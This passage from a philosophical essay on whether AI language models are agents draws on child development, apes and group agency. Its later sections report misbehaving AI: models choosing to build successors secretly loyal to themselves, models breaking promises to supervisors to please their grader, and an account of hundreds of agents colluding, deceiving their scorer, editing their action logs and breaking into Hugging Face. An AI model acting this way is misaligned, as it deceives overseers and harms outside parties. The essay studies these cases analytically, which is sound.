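However, other twin studies have found that fraternal twins are about as alike as identical twins in understanding minds, which suggests that the similarity comes from family environment rather than genes. Medical Xpress (2024) describes one in which twins from better-off and better-educated families resembled each other in judging how confident a partner was, whether or not they were identical. This supports the idea that upbringing matters, but it also means that family income and education could explain some of the correlations with mind-mindedness.

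Foster families might help to separate genes from upbringing, because foster parents usually don't share the child's genes. Foster parents can be mind-minded. In a group of about 20 families in *A Cohort Study on the Effect of Parental Mind-Mindedness*, the foster mothers scored higher on mind-mindedness than the biological mothers.

There is some evidence against the explanation that perceptive children simply lead their mothers to talk more about thoughts and feelings. Meins and colleagues cite a study in which children's early understanding of minds did not predict how much their mothers later talked about thoughts and feelings. It is less clear how the mothers' remarks might help. Meins and colleagues had suspected that children learned words for thoughts and feelings from these remarks, but two-year-olds whose mothers made more appropriate remarks did not know more of these words. They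 did tend to understand more words in general at four, which seemed to account for part, but not all, of the link between their mothers' remarks and their test scores.

Appropriate remarks went with better scores, but non-attuned remarks did not. Two-year-olds whose mothers had made more non-attuned remarks were also less likely to take up somebody else's idea in pretend play, such as using a cardboard box as a garage. The accuracy of the attributions therefore seems to matter, which it shouldn't much if attributing thoughts to babies were enough to turn them into thinkers. So there must already be something in the baby for the remarks to describe correctly.

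An interpretivist could reply, correctly, that the researchers were only comparing the mother's attribution with their own. But the researchers based theirs on what the baby was looking at and doing, which is the kind of evidence that most interpretivists say a correct attribution must fit. In any case, the tests measure how well children understand other minds rather than whether they are agents, and a baby who keeps reaching for a watch is already a minimal agent.

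### Telling children that they are tidy

Parents also credit children with good qualities that they don't yet have. McGeer thinks such remarks can come true, as when a father tells his daughter that she wants to give her brother a turn. Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tested similar remarks in American schools. They repeatedly told one group of fifth-graders (about ten years old) that they were neat and tidy, told another group that they *should* be, and told a third group nothing.

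In Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, children who were told that they were tidy improved their use of the wastebasket considerably more than children who were told that they ought to be tidy, and more than a third group. Second-graders who were repeatedly told that they were good at maths also improved their scores more than children in the other conditions. The last tests took place several weeks after the first.

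One possible reason is that a child who is told she ought to be tidy can infer that her teacher thinks she isn't. One set of experiments from the 1970s is not enough reason to expect such large benefits everywhere. But the experiments compared different messages directly, so they are better evidence of a cause than a correlation between mothers' remarks and children's scores is.

These findings are evidence about tidiness and arithmetic, not about agency, because telling a child that she ought to pick up her litter treats her as an agent just as much as telling her that she is a tidy person. To find out what being treated as an agent does for children, we would need a comparison group of children whom nobody treated as agents, and creating one would be unethical.

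### Apes, pets and dolls

People have come closer to running it with apes, some of which they have raised almost like children. Kanzi, a bonobo, grew up in close contact with people who taught him to communicate using lexigrams, symbols that stand for words. Researchers call this kind of upbringing "enculturation", and *Experimental investigation of orangutans' lithic percussive and sharp stone tool behaviours* describes Kanzi as perhaps one of the most extreme cases.

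Enculturated apes do differ from others. According to *Learning from communication versus observation in great apes*, they pay much more attention to people than apes raised by their mothers do. Orangutans raised by people are better at understanding gestures that refer to things, and young chimpanzees and orangutans raised by people tend to copy what they have seen someone do, even without a reward. *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* mentions an experiment in which enculturated chimpanzees were better than others at choosing a rake that would work.

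Pointing is the best behavior for comparing apes with babies. *A gestural repertoire of 1- to 2-year-old human children* reports that wild apes don't seem to point with an index finger. Captive apes do point, usually with the whole hand, but typically only to ask for something. Human children also point to share their interest in something, to tell people where things are, and to ask questions.

This is roughly what we would expect if Vygotsky's account were partly right. When a captive ape stretches towards food that it can't reach, a keeper may hand the food over, and the ape may learn to ask. But getting responses from people doesn't seem to be enough to make an ape point at a bird just so that somebody else will see it.

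An ape in a human home also gets toys, tools, company and a great deal of training, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from what people attribute to it. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that infant chimpanzees developed better social abilities in an enriched nursery than in a standard one, and that adult chimpanzees with a deprived early life did worse on a test of flexible thinking than those raised by their mothers. So a good upbringing helps apes even when other apes provide it. According to *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, some researchers think a human upbringing fundamentally transforms how an ape's mind develops, while others think its effects are more limited.

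Pets and dolls show the limits of treating something as an agent more clearly. A family may talk to its dog as much as to its baby, offer it choices and accuse it of sulking. The dog will learn some words and a good deal about the family's habits, but it will never explain its actions. A girl may treat her doll even more like a person, and the doll will learn nothing. Vygotsky's account allows for such limits. Although he traced our higher abilities to relations between people, he also wrote that "Culture creates nothing, it only modifies natural data".

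### What people write about AI

Language models learn from what people write, including a lot of writing about AI. Novels and AI safety research often describe AI systems that deceive their makers or try to gain power. Some researchers worry that a model trained on such text will learn to behave the same way. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system is, roughly, one that pursues aims that conflict with what people want from it.

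Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four fairly small models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the text about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of computer-written stories, articles and lectures, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. When a lot was at stake, AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

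The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions about what to do in an imaginary situation. For example, a model has to design its own successor, and can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The extra documents dealt with situations like those in some of the questions but not others. The models chose the bad option this often:

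| What the model learned from | Questions that the extra documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the bad one half the time, so the figures of 45 and 51 per cent may mean only that those models had little preference. The extra documents about bad behaviour also made no difference to the questions they didn't cover. The evidence that good examples lead to good choices is much stronger. Memorising the examples can't easily explain this effect, because it was about as large on questions the examples didn't cover. Removing text about AI also helped, so what people ordinarily write about AI probably does make models choose somewhat worse.

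All four models then had the same further training, of the kind developers use to make models helpful and safe. The differences became smaller but did not disappear. When the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one that had learned from good examples chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one that had learned from ordinary text. Oddly, the model that had learned from bad examples now did better than the one that had learned from ordinary text. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The models also only chose between two written answers, which is very different from taking action.

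The experiment suggests that describing AI systems in a certain way can make a model choose in that way. It doesn't show whether describing them as agents makes a model more of an agent. The good and bad documents both describe AI systems that consider their options and choose between them, and the model that had seen very little about AI could still answer the questions. To test the effect of attributing agency, researchers could compare these documents with ones that describe AI systems as mere tools, but they would have to measure something other than good behaviour, such as how well each model keeps pursuing a goal when circumstances change.

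### Taking the attribution away

Even if that experiment succeeded, it would show only that attribution is a cause of agency. The claim that attribution is constitutive of agency is different, and we can test it by imagining that people stop attributing agency to something while everything else stays the same. The thing will still be an agent if attribution was only a cause, just as a singer can still sing when her teachers stop praising her. But if attribution was constitutive, the thing will stop being an agent at once, just as a banknote stops being money when everybody stops recognising it.

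The trained models are an easy case. If someone deleted every document about AI tomorrow, these models would answer exactly as they do today, because nothing inside them would have changed. The instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless is a harder case, because its effect presumably ends when someone removes it. But the instruction is part of the model's input, so removing it does not leave everything else the same.

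People are harder to test because they notice how others treat them. The hermit who mends his roof is still an agent, but thirty years alone may have changed him in other ways, so we need a case too brief for such changes. Suppose a woman is walking alone in the hills, and at noon everyone else resolves never again to talk to her, listen to her or blame her for anything. If a minute later she comes to a fork in the path, remembers that the left-hand way is boggy, and goes right, she is obviously still acting for a reason.

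This doesn't count against interpretivists who require only that attribution be possible, since an interpreter could have made sense of her choice just as easily after noon as before.

However, she can no longer do some things. Suppose her job is to buy supplies for a company, and the company also withdrew her authority at noon. She could fill in the same order form with the same intention as last week, but she would no longer be buying anything on the company's behalf. Similarly, a woman whom the state has struck off the electoral register can mark a piece of paper and put it in the ballot box, but she hasn't voted. So some kinds of action depend on other people's recognition, and she can no longer perform those, but she is still an agent.

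Vygotsky's baby comes closer, because when she first stretches towards the toy, only her mother takes the movement as a request. If it is a request at this stage, it is one only because her mother takes it that way. But even if her mother saw it as mere stretching, the baby would still be trying to get the toy. A year later she will mean the gesture as a request, and it will be one even if her mother ignores it. Her mother's attribution will then be only part of the history of how she learned to make requests.

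The best example of attribution helping to make an agent may be a group. Suppose all the members of a chess club wake up one morning with no idea that the club can decide or own anything. They are the same people with the same abilities, but the committee will make no more decisions and nobody will carry out the ones it has made. The club has stopped being an agent. A realist can rightly object that more than attribution has changed, since the members' attitudes were the working parts of the club, as neurons are of a brain. But those attitudes include attributions of agency to the club. So attribution by its own members, though not by outsiders, seems to be part of what makes a club an agent. The club could go on meeting and making decisions if nobody else had heard of it.

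A defender of the social-practice view could say that the woman in the hills, like the hermit, still treats herself as an agent, so we would not have fully withdrawn the attribution unless she stopped. But if she could no longer question or direct herself, she would have lost some of her abilities, and a realist would also expect that to make her less of an agent. If Vygotsky is right, these abilities began in relations between people and have since become her own.

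The defender could also say that what matters is the woman's past. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and it is still a sunburn after dark. Similarly, being an agent might consist partly in having grown up among people who treated you as one, and that would still be true of her if everyone stopped treating her as an agent at noon. We can test this version by imagining an exact copy of the woman, assembled at the fork a moment ago, with no past. The copy would seem to remember the bog, and she would go right. The studies of children can't support the claim that she isn't acting, because they only show how people acquire abilities that the copy would already have.

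## Are language models agents or imitations of agents?

An exact copy of the woman in the hills would behave like an agent because its inner workings would be the same as hers. Language models are harder to judge. They learn from text that people wrote, so they might show signs of agency because they are agents, or only because they imitate the people who wrote it.

When a language model debugs software, its output may include statements that it wants to find the cause and apologies when tests fail. Programmers have posted millions of messages like these, and the model learned to continue such text. Clever Hans also learned from people, but he learned only when to start and stop tapping, and could not draw on descriptions of how a horse that understood arithmetic would behave.

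### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch have described a similar difficulty about sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain. Researchers who want to know whether crabs feel pain look for behavioural markers, such as guarding a wound. But a language model, unlike a crab, has learned from people how a creature in pain behaves. This leads to the gaming problem, which Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* explains. A system could show every marker because it is sentient, or because it has learned how to persuade us that it is. In a passage that LSE (2023) quotes, Andrews and Birch add that a system that felt nothing could still serve many of its objectives by persuading users that it was sentient.

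Someone can fake pain without being in pain, but deliberately faking a goal requires having some goal. Someone who fakes ambition to get a job, for example, still wants the job. Likewise, if a model deliberately persuaded people that it had goals because this served some objective, it would already be acting on a goal. That would make it at least a minimal agent, even if we were wrong about what it wanted.

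A model might still produce the signs of agency without any such objective, because they are common in the text it learned to continue. In that case, "I want to find the cause" is almost worthless as evidence. If a real agent and a system that merely continues programmers' messages would each say it 95 times in 100, hearing it shouldn't change anyone's opinion about which one is talking. Better evidence would be something a model couldn't easily get from human text, or something that depends on how the model works.

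### Reasons to credit models with beliefs and desires

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found a possible example of agency in the way models use names. They first defend the view that a language model is more like a library than a librarian. A photocopied letter means something because somebody wrote the original, and a model's sentences, even new ones, might get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text. But a model can also make up a name for something new. Suppose it finds a fault that appears only at midnight and calls it "the Cinderella bug" for the rest of the job. Nobody had used that name for that fault before, so the connection can't come from human text. If a colleague had made up the name, we would say that she intended it to stand for the fault.

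Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretivists can say the same about the model, because for an interpretivist it has an intention if crediting it with one explains its behaviour well. This conclusion is modest, since very simple creatures could have intentions in this sense, and it doesn't follow that the model is conscious or even intelligent. Someone who rejects interpretivism could say that the name gets its meaning only when a person reads it and understands which fault it stands for. That is harder to believe if the model finds the fault, names it and fixes it overnight with nobody reading.

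Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein ask whether anything inside a language model represents the world, and whether the model has stable dispositions to act. They think that something inside the model does represent the world, and there is some direct evidence for this. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, reports that Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and times, even when the researchers varied the prompts.

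But an atlas also represents where cities are, and it doesn't want anything. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about dispositions to act. They think the way models play games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires would produce, but that the data aren't decisive. For them, the crucial question is whether a model's output is stable enough that the best explanation is that the model is promoting a goal.

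Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further and argue that advanced models have the full range of beliefs, desires and intentions. They start with everyday observations, for example that a model answered a question or suggested a change. Answering a question normally requires knowing something, knowing requires believing, and acting requires intending. They reject the objection that a model is *just* a program for predicting words. Dennett made a similar point about people, who have minds even though each is made of about a hundred trillion mindless cells.

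But the gaming problem affects Cappelen and Dever's first step. We also say that a pocket calculator answered a question, without supposing that it knows any arithmetic. They need a reason to take "answered a question" literally for the model but not for the calculator.

For Dennett, being predictable from the intentional stance is what makes something an agent. List treats it as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. We have good reason to believe in gravity because it explains so well how things move. Similarly, List thinks that if we can't explain what a system does without crediting it with beliefs and goals, we have good evidence that it really has them.

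He also has a test for whether such a state causes an action. Suppose you raise your arm, intending to vote yes. Your intention caused the action if you wouldn't have raised your arm without it, and if you would also have raised your arm with the same intention in similar circumstances. A particular pattern of firing neurons usually fails this test, because you would also have raised your arm if the pattern had been slightly different. List thinks we should apply the same test to AI systems, and that a system's goals may sometimes explain its actions better than its algorithms do.

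This approach makes agency harder to fake, because agency depends on the best explanation of the behaviour, not on how human it looks. But explaining fiction also seems to require attributing desires. We can't make sense of what Hamlet says without mentioning that he wants revenge, yet Hamlet isn't an agent. The full explanation adds that Shakespeare was writing what such a man would say. Some philosophers think we should explain a language model's words in much the same way.

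### Who is playing the part?

Murray Shanahan describes a conversation with a model as role play. The model learned to continue text, and the text in front of it is a conversation with a helpful assistant, so it produces what such an assistant would say. Shanahan illustrates this with a game of twenty questions. The model says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If we ask what the object was, then rewind the conversation and ask again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. A person would have chosen the object at the start, but the model seems never to have had a particular one in mind. (A model that can make private notes before it answers could write down its choice, and would then have no need to improvise.)

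Fintan Mallory applies a similar idea to the people who talk to chatbots. Philosophers have given three main kinds of reason to deny that a chatbot's words mean anything: the words lack the right connections with things in the world, the chatbot has no intentions, and it doesn't take part in our linguistic conventions. Mallory thinks we can still make sense of the words through make-believe. People who do this needn't be deluded, and they can learn facts from it, as a reader can learn about Victorian London from a novel.

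Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye rely on the second of these reasons. To tell somebody that the tests have passed, a speaker normally has to intend the listener to believe it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have such intentions. This conflicts directly with the interpretivist explanation of new names. Asking the model what it intended wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it would give a suitable answer whether or not it had the intention.

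If a conversation with a model is role play, we should ask who is playing the part. An actor who plays Hamlet has intentions that Hamlet lacks, such as making himself heard at the back of the theatre. If the model plays the assistant as an actor would, it has intentions too, and there is an agent behind the character. Shanahan doesn't think there is one. But then nobody is playing the part, so the comparison with actors leaves out what makes acting a performance.

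The character itself might be the agent. Some philosophers argue that a character that emerges in a conversation can be a real pattern in Dennett's sense, even if several copies of the model take turns producing its words. Hamlet can't be an agent in this way, because his lines are fixed. If someone in the audience shouted that the sword was poisoned, he would still fight the duel, whereas the assistant would answer a warning and might change its plans.

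The comparison with fiction also becomes weaker when the model uses real tools. An actor playing a surgeon doesn't cut anybody. If he opened up a real patient, found that her appendix wasn't where he expected, searched for it and took it out, he might still be pretending to be a surgeon, but he wouldn't be pretending to remove an appendix. Similarly, a model playing a programmer really changes the files. Shanahan accepts that role play can have real effects, noting that people tricked into sending money would get little comfort from learning that the trickster was only playing a role.

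So an imitation programmer that keeps trying until the software works is really pursuing a goal. By the minimal definition it is an agent, because its goal and its information about the tests guide what it does. It may still be an imitation by a more demanding definition. Shea denies that current AI systems have purposes of their own. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) look for a position between accounts that overstate what language models are and accounts that understate it. Barandiaran's earlier requirement that an agent maintain itself would exclude the programmer however well it worked.

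The role-play view is most useful as a warning about which goals to attribute to a language model. When an assistant says it cares about honesty, we learn what the character is like, but the model might later play a character with different goals.

### Quasi-agents

David Chalmers suggests a way to talk about language models without first deciding whether they are agents. As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. Chalmers is only introducing terms, whereas an interpretivist would say that being interpretable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. Two programmers can then agree that a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and predict which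 commands it will use, even if they disagree about whether it believes anything.

Chalmers says that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover the floor. Congdon objects that ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, would also have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, although talking to a modern model seems different in kind. The objection is fair if we want to distinguish agents from imitations, but Chalmers wants a description that people can accept whether they think the model is an agent or an imitation.

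We also need to know which thing is the quasi-agent. In the abstract of a Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. A thread is a series of steps, each starting with the record of the conversation so far. The model itself is a set of numbers that does nothing until a computer uses it. The computer isn't a good candidate either, because it may handle many conversations at once, and one conversation may move between several computers. On this view, a thousand people talking to the same model are talking to a thousand quasi-agents.

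Congdon doubts that threads are so unified. In principle, models from two different companies could take turns writing one word each, and he expects the result would still make sense. The impression of one continuing speaker might then come from the reader. He also points out that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse immediately if someone tells it to play a villain. He thinks a state that one instruction can reverse is more like a prediction about the context than a state of mind.

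Chalmers responds to this kind of worry by arguing that models are consistent enough, in enough areas, for us to interpret them. An actor who plays a villain still has her own beliefs, and some of them, such as where the stage ends, stay the same throughout the play. So it matters how much stays the same in a model when the wording or the role changes.

### Whether preferences hold steady

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. If a model's preferences are consistent, then when it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Larger models' choices fitted a single consistent ranking better than smaller models' choices did, which is some evidence that the choices aren't random.

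But a model could have a consistent ranking for one form of question and a different ranking for another. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys that try to measure which culture's values a model shares. The models' answers varied a good deal with question format, and a model that agreed with a culture on some issues didn't reliably agree with it on others. Telling a model to take a particular culture's perspective had erratic effects.

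Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung (2025) compared language models' stated preferences with their behavior. The models could explore a virtual environment and choose what to talk about, and some choices had costs or rewards. Their stated preferences generally matched their choices, though more closely in some models than in others. However, their answers to a questionnaire about their own welfare changed when the researchers altered the prompts in ways that shouldn't have mattered.

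People's choices depend on wording too. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When one response was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When the same response was described as letting 400 people die, only 22 per cent did. Nobody concluded that these people weren't agents. But we can't say which response they really preferred, and the same is true of many of the preferences that researchers attribute to models.

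A more informative test would be to change what a model believes about the results of its actions and see whether its choices change to match. Adams and Dickinson did something similar when they made rats dislike the food they had been getting by pressing a lever.

### Serving the grader

Developers often train a model by having an automatic grader score its work, then adjusting the model to make high-scoring work more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. We usually can't tell which, because developers try to build graders that reward what they want.

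In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish models that aim to please their grader from models that aim to serve their users. One way to do this is to tell a model in its instructions that its grader and its users want different things, but models told this sometimes recognised the test. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward it for acting like a loyal assistant. The gaming problem therefore also arises when testing which goal a model has.

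The researchers therefore changed what the models believed by training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and news reports. One copy of a model, for example, learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code, while the developer's leaders preferred single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on this information, so the copies had no examples to imitate.

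An earlier version of the experiment failed because it gave the models only one party's preference. When told that European law favoured a certain style, a model that had learned to please the leaders inferred that the leaders favoured it too, and adopted it. Giving the two parties opposite preferences makes it harder for the model to assume that they agree.

Let R₁ be how often a model uses double quotation marks when it believes the grader wants them and the leaders don't, and R₂ how often it uses them when it believes the reverse. The measure is

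log[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log[R₂ / (1 − R₂)].

A positive result means that the model favors the grader. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. The method nearly always identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because its training hadn't fully worked.

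They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from four stages of its training, all without safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leaders.

Another test had more at stake than quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then had to choose between keeping its promise and finishing its task. It broke the promise this often:

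| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leaders want honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The formula above gives a difference of about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version also changed its behaviour much more than the early one in a second test, where the model could falsify a report.

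Someone who saw only the late version's actions might conclude that it often breaks promises or that it usually keeps them, depending on which copy they observed. The hypothesis that it tries to satisfy the grader explains both patterns. Like Adams and Dickinson's rats, it had to combine two things it had learned separately: what the grader rewards and how to get that result in this task. The experiment also comes close to List's test for causes, since changing the belief changed the action.

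Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run, and mostly short tasks. The increase was clear in two of their four main sets of coding tasks, but the evidence was mixed in the other two. The extra training might have changed more than the beliefs it targeted. Better evidence that the method measures something real comes from two models that learned to cheat on coding tests when Redwood Research, a separate group, trained them. In one set of tasks, the effect of the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

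The method can't show whether the grader's approval is a model's final goal or a means to something else. A defender of the role-play view could also say that the model has learned to play a character who pleases graders. But this character would have to keep the same aim while writing code, making promises and filling in reports, and would have to act on new information about how to achieve it. That would meet the minimal definition of pursuing a goal, whether we attribute the goal to the model or to the character. The aim also appeared in separate conversations, so it seems to belong to the trained model and not just to a single conversation thread.

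### The agents that entered Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a good source for asking what a motive explains that a list of actions doesn't.

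OpenAI had given each agent a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a secret piece of text to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many of their exercises were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours, some agents had worked out the secret text without doing the exercise.

The agents could have stopped there if they had only wanted the answers. Instead, they worked for days on ways to deceive the program that would score them, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that they mainly hoped to learn how the scoring worked, and that stealing answers seems to have mattered less. They had read a paper about the exercises and believed that the scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject any answer they had obtained improperly.

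The agents were mistaken in thinking that OpenAI was running that check. They could have got full marks by handing in the text they already had. A list of their actions wouldn't explain why hundreds of them went to so much trouble over something they didn't need. Their behaviour makes sense if they wanted to pass and had a false belief about what passing required.

This explanation also predicts other behavior that METR found. Agents that knew the secret text sometimes warned newcomers not to look at it, since the scorer might count that against them. Many wanted to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering the record of their reasoning, which they seemed to think the scorer wouldn't see. The explanation also predicts that most of them would have handed in their answers and stopped if they had learned that there was no check, but nobody has tested this.

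Wanting to pass doesn't explain why some agents agreed to experiments that could make them fail their own exercises but might give the others useful information. Several of these agents thought they had little chance of passing anyway, and other agents pressured them. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. So they may have wanted to help one another, or may just have tended to do what other agents asked. We could distinguish these explanations by seeing whether such an agent would still take the risk if it could help the others but hadn't been asked.

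Some of the evidence about motives comes from what the agents wrote while they were reasoning, which may not show what made them act. The investigators also relied heavily on an AI model to read about 1,300 very long records, and they found that it often accepted the agent's point of view without questioning it. This was probably more charity than Davidson requires of an interpreter. The case for the motive is stronger because the motive also fits what the agents did, often to their own considerable detriment.

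It is less clear whether the agents together formed a further agent. In Franklin and Rachman's interview *Q&A* (2026), List says that a crowd moving through a public square isn't a group agent because it isn't organised in the right way. The agents in July shared what they had learned, gave one another jobs, and had rules for vetoing each other's plans. But these rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. As a group, they were perhaps like the neighbours with the noisy bonfires after they had begun to elect a committee but before they had agreed to follow its decisions.
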